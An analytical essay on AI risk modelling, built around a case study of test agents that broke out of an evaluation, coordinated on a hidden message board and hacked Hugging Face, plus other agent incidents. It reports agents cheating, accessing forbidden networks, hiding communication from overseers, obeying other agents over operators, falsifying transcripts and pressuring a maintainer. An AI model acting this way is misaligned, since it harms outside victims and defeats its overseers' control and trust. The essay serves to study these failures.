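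Multiplying the averages of the factors gives the right expected loss only if the factors are unrelated. Suppose a warehouse holds $10 million of goods half the time and nothing the other half, and thieves always rob it when it is full and never when it is empty. The average threat is 0.5 and the average consequence is $5 million, so the formula gives $2.5 million. The true expected loss is 0.5 × $10 million, or $5 million. A second warehouse always holds $6 million of goods and has a 60% chance of a robbery, so its expected loss is $3.6 million. The formula would rank the second warehouse as the greater risk, even though the first has the larger expected loss.

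The other problem is that attackers respond to defences, as Pieters and colleagues also point out for electricity networks. Suppose a fraudster tries once a year to steal $100,000 from the company that has the invoice assistant. An attack through invoices has a 40% chance of success, and one through payroll has a 30% chance. The company can afford either a strict check on invoices or a lighter check on both.

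| | Invoices | Payroll | Expected loss if the fraudster stays with invoices | Expected loss if the fraudster picks the better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new check | 40% | 30% | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Strict check on invoices | 10% | 30% | $10,000 | $30,000 |
| Lighter check on both | 24% | 18% | $24,000 | $24,000 |

The company will choose the strict check if it treats the threat as fixed, and the lighter one if it expects the fraudster to adapt.

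### Replies to the objection

Cox instead proposes modelling the attacker's choice directly with a simple form of game theory, as in the last column of the table. According to the passage quoted in SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism*, the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then uses those predictions to choose a defence.

Such a model requires more knowledge of the attacker, including what they want, what else they could attack and what they know about the defences. A fraudster who hasn't heard about the strict check will keep trying invoices, and the simple formula will be right. The ransomware groups in the scenario above are opportunists who attack any suitable company with the right flaw. Their behaviour hardly changes when one company fixes its web application, so that company can reasonably treat the number of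 attempts as constant. But if most companies fix theirs, the groups will probably change their methods.

Another reply is to build the responses into the numerical model. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) consider this technically possible in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, their report on a workshop of 22 experts. For example, an analyst could add the defender's reactions to the calculation, or simulate attackers and defenders adapting to each other. A standard Bayesian network can't contain loops, so it can't directly show an attack changing a defence that then changes the next attack. Adding relationships also requires more estimates, and the number of possible pairwise links grows from ten among five factors to 45 among ten. Updating the models often is simpler, but workshop participants worried that the field has too few resources to keep up.

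Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't modelled how defenders might use AI, and that their models will need frequent updates. They advise against using their exact figures for decisions, but think the models can help compare and rank risks. Jackson and colleagues similarly argue that two models might give different estimates of the total damage but the same ranking of two safeguards.

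This is only a partial answer, since the formula gives a wrong ranking in the warehouse example. The answer holds best when the same error affects both sides of a comparison. If there were really 40 ransomware groups instead of 10, and AI increased their number by the same 20%, all the totals would be four times as high, but AI would still multiply the harm by 2.4. Comparisons between safeguards are less reliable because attackers may respond to each one differently.

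### Checks against real attacks

Nobody has properly tested these estimates against observed attacks. An insurer can compare a flood model with flood records, but Jackson and colleagues say AI risk models have no equivalent records. Even for cyberattacks, sources disagree about the damage, and reports seldom record what AI contributed. As more criminals use AI, it will also become harder to observe what they could do without it.

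In one rough comparison, Murray and colleagues scaled up the ransoms in their scenario to all of the roughly 3,000 people they assume carry out ransomware attacks, and got about $600 million a year. The research company Chainalysis put the actual total for 2024 at $813 million. The figures are reassuringly close, but ransoms make up only a fifth of the estimated harm, and the comparison doesn't test AI's effect.

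Other figures in the same paper fit less well. Victims of LockBit, once the leading ransomware supplier, paid $91 million after about 1,700 attacks in the United States, or roughly $53,000 per attack, compared with $165,000 in the scenario. LockBit's victims included companies of other sizes, which may explain the difference. Using the lower figure would reduce the estimate of total harm by only about 14%, because recovery costs are much larger than ransom payments.

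The scenario also implies 128 successful attacks of this kind a year (10 × 200 × 0.064), which investigators could try to count. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) points out that a number is much easier to prove wrong than a word such as "significantly".

In the meantime, analysts can vary each input to see which ones change the result most, though this tests only the risk model's stability, not its accuracy. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes using benchmark scores to predict how much a new AI model would help people cause harm, and running trials with human participants as spot checks. Such trials could replace some of the experts' guesses about an attack's chance of success, but they wouldn't show how many people want to attack.

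### Where accidents appear

All nine scenarios begin with someone who means harm, and none has a separate term for accidents. Accidents affect the numbers only by making an attack easier. For example, the 80% chance of disrupting the victim's business takes account of a report that 58% of backups fail when companies try to restore them. An analyst can't tell from the final figure how much of the harm better backups would prevent, or how often they would help when there was no attack.

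An analyst could add accidents as a separate sum, as in the joint tree for the invoice assistant. Jackson and colleagues describe a framework for finding hazards from an AI system's incompetence as well as its competence, although their paper concentrates on misuse and some kinds of loss of control.

An AI system that breaks into a company without a human attacker, as Claude models did during hacking tests, doesn't fit any of the nine scenarios. An analyst would have to replace the number of attackers with something like the number of test runs, and estimate how often a run escapes its limits.

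## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion, carried out by AI models under test

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers. No human chose the target or ordered an attack. The case is therefore a useful test of both methods that start from a list of attackers and those that look for causes of failure.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that gained access to some internal datasets and credentials. The company couldn't tell whether the agents ran on a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or on a downloadable model without restrictions, and it reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

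Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. It had been running them on ExploitGym, a test with 898 hacking tasks. Each task requires the model to exploit a specified vulnerability and retrieve a secret piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI said the models had broken into Hugging Face to look for the test's solutions.

OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, traces the events back to the spring:

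| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note in a shared software service, asking other agents for a missing file |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using this improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call team advises that it needn't stop |
| 4–7 July | Heavy use by agents brings the service down; OpenAI finds that someone has taken control of it, rebuilds it and resumes testing |
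| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19–20 July | An alert leads OpenAI to its agents' activity, and it finds the link to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

OpenAI therefore had at least three warnings before the intrusion. The leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board or what it meant. Hugging Face missed a warning too. Its security software detected the first signs of an attack but, according to *Deviant Machines* (2026), didn't rate the alert serious enough to notify the on-call team.

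### The causes OpenAI names

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identifies four patterns in the models' behaviour: cheating, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. It adds that the usual safeguards were missing.

Some ExploitGym tasks may have no solution. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one ((93% ÷ 198) ÷ (7% ÷ 700)).

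The agents also rarely gave up. OpenAI let some of them work for much longer than its customers can, and agents with more time were more likely to join the message board. The effects of impossible tasks and persistence are hard to separate, because an agent that can't solve its task also has more time to find the board.

Training had sometimes rewarded cheating. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It got hold of the original, copied it and received a high reward. OpenAI found that agents probed their surroundings in unauthorised ways more often as one of the main model's training runs went on.

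Some agents hesitated but went ahead after receiving messages from other agents. One agent reasoned that its instructions didn't cover harming a real company's systems, so it paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation. But some agents read the message board and refused to take part.

To measure the most the models could do, OpenAI had reduced their tendency to refuse hacking requests and left out its production safeguards. It also wasn't monitoring their written reasoning during these tests. OpenAI later found that using ChatGPT's instructions and software could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during the test by a factor of more than 100. It also says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the intrusion. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitoring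 after learning what to look for.

### What outside investigators found

The SANS Internet Storm Center, which publishes security advice, was sceptical of the early disclosures. Its *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* points out that a story about a dangerously powerful model also advertises the model, and recommends treating the story as marketing until someone independent confirms it.

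Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) confirms much of the story. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 of them found the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

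METR disagrees with OpenAI's first account of the motive. In METR's account, many agents already had a way to produce the correct flags, but they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained them and to reject any obtained by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how agents obtained the flags, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores.

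The investigation mostly covered 7 to 13 July. Its agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked and whether its planned fixes are adequate. OpenAI supplied the data and could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says OpenAI removed nothing important without an explicit note. The researchers relied on AI models to read most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, and they describe these models as often unreliable. Agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, apparently on a small scale.

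### Coding the case

Nobody appears to have applied the established frameworks to the incident, so the coding here is retrospective analysis, not a finding of either investigation.

| | What Hugging Face reported on 16 July | What the August reports add |
|---|---|---|
| Cause of failure | Software flaws at Hugging Face | Impossible tasks, rewarded cheating, messages between agents and missing safeguards at OpenAI |
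| Identity | An unknown AI agent system | OpenAI models under test, with no human attacker |
| Capability | Thousands of actions in a coordinated campaign | About 700 cooperating agents, which found previously unknown flaws |
| Intent | Unknown | To pass a test, mainly by learning how it was scored |
| Target | Part of Hugging Face's production systems | Hugging Face, because agents expected it to hold material about the test |

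The intent row changed most. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) rules out a hidden backdoor and prompt injection as explanations, and finds no evidence that the model wanted to do harm for its own sake. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, quotes a Hugging Face employee who noticed that the agents sent every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates the result. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, calls the incident an "accidental cyberattack".

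Of the four kinds of threat source in NIST's 2012 guide to risk assessment, three could fit.

If the source was adversarial, the agents would probably score Very High for capability, because they found their own openings and coordinated their attacks. They would score High for targeting, because they pursued one company after studying it. The closest level for intent is Moderate, which covers attackers who want specific information and are concerned about detection. But when the agents reasoned about hiding their tracks, it was to fool the scoring program, not people.

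If the source was accidental, OpenAI's staff made the mistakes: they ran a test that contained impossible tasks and let it continue after an alert. Those mistakes explain why the agents had the opportunity, but not why they went to Hugging Face.

If the source was structural, OpenAI's controls failed under conditions their designers hadn't expected. OpenAI had designed the controls to stop unauthorised network activity, so it had considered the danger but underestimated the models.

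The best way to classify the source of the intrusion seems to depend on who is analysing it. For Hugging Face, the source was adversarial in every way that affected its defence. The company stopped the intrusion on its own systems before it knew whose agents were responsible. For OpenAI, "structural" fits best, with staff mistakes as a contributing cause, because that label points to problems OpenAI can fix, such as broken tasks and missing monitors.

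However, calling the cause "structural" could also mislead OpenAI, because it may suggest that fixing the known fault is enough, as with replacing a worn-out part. OpenAI rebuilt its software service and closed the known gaps, but agents were back on the internet about a day after testing resumed. When attackers adapt to defences in this way, NIST calls it threat shifting. OpenAI therefore needs to test its controls as if against an attacker, even if it records the cause as structural.

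The messages between agents also make likelihood harder to estimate. A company can count its test runs more easily than its potential attackers, but one run can affect another. Suppose each of 20,000 isolated agents has a one-in-20,000 chance of escaping. On average, one will escape. If it can tell the others how it did so, hundreds may follow. An analyst who multiplied the number of runs by the chance per run would correctly estimate how many agents escape on their own but greatly underestimate the harm.

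### What each method would have missed

A list of attackers would probably have left out OpenAI's models. Intel's 22 archetypes include competitors, criminals and government spies, but not software being tested by another company. Ditz and colleagues include the AI system as a possible attacker in their threat model of human oversight, but they were considering attacks on the system's own overseers.

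This omission might not have hurt Hugging Face much. Many of the defences against a capable spy seeking its private data would also have helped here, including an alert that wakes someone up. The attacker's identity mattered more for stopping the activity at its source, which only OpenAI could do.

Adding "AI agent" to the list wouldn't have been enough to predict the attack either. Cox's approach is to work out which option is best for the attacker, but breaking into Hugging Face gained the agents nothing. An analyst would also have needed to know what the agents wrongly believed about the scoring.

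An analyst studying the causes of failure in the ExploitGym evaluation could have found the impossible tasks, the rewards for cheating and the missing monitors without profiling anyone. But if the analyst's diagram ended at the edge of OpenAI's network, it would have left out Hugging Face. The analyst could have described the failure as "an agent reaches the internet" without asking where the agent would go next.

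On 13 May, two months before the intrusion, an agent in training searched Hugging Face for a file it needed and tried to use an access token that someone had left exposed online. An analyst who asked where agents look when they can't find something would have had this incident as an example.

A joint method such as STPA-Sec, which looks for both accidental and deliberate causes of unsafe actions, might have connected the evaluation's flaws with the likely victim. The analyst could start by listing harm to another company as a loss. One unsafe action would be letting a test continue after agents had gone beyond their limits. The analyst would then ask why staff might do that and what an agent might do with the extra time. This would work only if the analyst included outside companies in the system diagram and assumed that the model might work against its controls, and STPA-Sec requires neither.

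Even then, OpenAI could hardly have known that Hugging Face's software would underrate the alert. Hugging Face could have found that weakness through its own analysis, without knowing about ExploitGym. A joint method could probably have identified the causes at OpenAI and the choice of target, but finding the weaknesses at both companies would have taken two analyses or a shared one.

### How US agencies class such an agent

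In October 2026, three US agencies published guidance that separates the agent's behaviour from the damage to its target. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. (The NSA is the National Security Agency, and CISA is the government's civilian cybersecurity agency.)

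The agencies define a "control incident" as agents taking significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the limits their operator has set. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it. If an agent attacks because of a prompt injection or a deliberate backdoor, the agencies consider its actions instructed and don't treat them as the primary cause of a control incident.

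A control incident is defined by its source, an AI system, and a cybersecurity incident by its target, a computer system or its information, so one event can be both. By these definitions, the July intrusion was a control incident at OpenAI and a cybersecurity incident at Hugging Face, which matches the conclusion that the two companies should code the case differently. This classification is also clearer than forcing the agents into the adversarial or structural category of NIST's older guide.

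An analyst may still find it hard to tell whether an action was uninstructed. OpenAI had told the agents to hack, but not to hack Hugging Face. The agent that waited for "GO" was following an instruction from another agent, which was neither its operator nor clearly an adversary. If a criminal had posted the same message, the action would count as instructed, although Hugging Face would have seen the same attack.

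Other schemes classify incidents simply by whether anyone meant to cause them. In-Q-Tel (2026), which invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, lists "unauthorized decisions" by AI as unintentional incidents, alongside user error. That category seems to fit OpenAI's intentions, but it is little help in describing an agent that keeps looking for a way in.

An opinion piece on the technology site TechRadar, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026), criticises the agencies' guidance for leaving victims exposed. The criticism is partly fair, since the guidance is mainly for the organisations that run the agents. Its recommendations to them do include coordinating with affected parties and setting up channels for outsiders to report incidents. But such a channel at OpenAI wouldn't have helped Hugging Face at first, because Hugging Face didn't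 know whose agents had broken in.

### The lessons OpenAI draws for threat models

OpenAI's main advice is to stop assuming that sophisticated attacks need continuous human direction, proceed one step at a time, or are slowed by human limits on attention and coordination. It expects criminals and states to use groups of agents deliberately, and to get better results than the accidental group did. If that happens, RAND's tiers will become even harder to apply.

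OpenAI also recommends several independent controls for each security goal, because it assumes agents will find the flaw in any single one. Tantawy and colleagues make a similar point about barriers in industrial plants. OpenAI wants companies to attack their own systems continuously with AI agents to check that controls still work after routine changes.

It has also changed its own procedures. When a severe alert comes in, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under that rule, the on-call team would probably have stopped the June run if someone had rated the alert as severe, but Hugging Face's experience shows that the rating step can fail.

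Hugging Face's main lesson from the intrusion is that other companies should have a downloadable AI model ready for responding to an attack. Its staff first tried to analyse the agents' activity with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack commands, so they switched to a downloadable model on their own servers. A threat model that covers only how an attacker gets in would miss this problem.

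### Other attacks that nobody ordered

The July 2026 intrusion showed that an attack can happen without a human attacker, which an analyst could previously have dismissed as speculation. But a single case can't show how often such attacks will happen, which of the causes OpenAI gave were necessary, or whether any of the methods would have prevented this one.

Anthropic's models also broke into real organisations during tests. In August, the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed that an agent had tried to put malicious code into an open-source project. Without being told to, it invented online identities to pressure the person who approved changes (Alspach, 2026, *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing*).

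Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reports that Australia's government says an OpenAI agent hacked a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, in June 2026 and accessed non-public files. But Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, found that the site's own code directed visitors to an address that required no login, so the access may not have been a hack.

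*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) collected reports of incidents involving AI agents and rebuilt 96 of them offline. Of the 72 with real-world harm, 62 (86%) had no attacker. In most of these, the agents did what their task required but overlooked an ordinary hazard, such as a test database that was also the live one. In the Hugging Face intrusion, by contrast, many agents recognised that they were going beyond their task and continued anyway.

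Wang and colleagues also test whether a reported cause is the real one by running agents on two versions of an incident that differ only in that cause. In their version of the Medicare case, agents entered a restricted area in 14 of 15 runs when the browser had a saved login, and in none of 30 control runs. So the saved login mattered in the replication, but if Martin is right about the portal, the Australian incident may have happened differently.

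OpenAI could test its own explanation in a similar way. It could run ExploitGym in a sealed environment with and without the 198 unsolved tasks, give every agent the same amount of time, and count how many try to get out.
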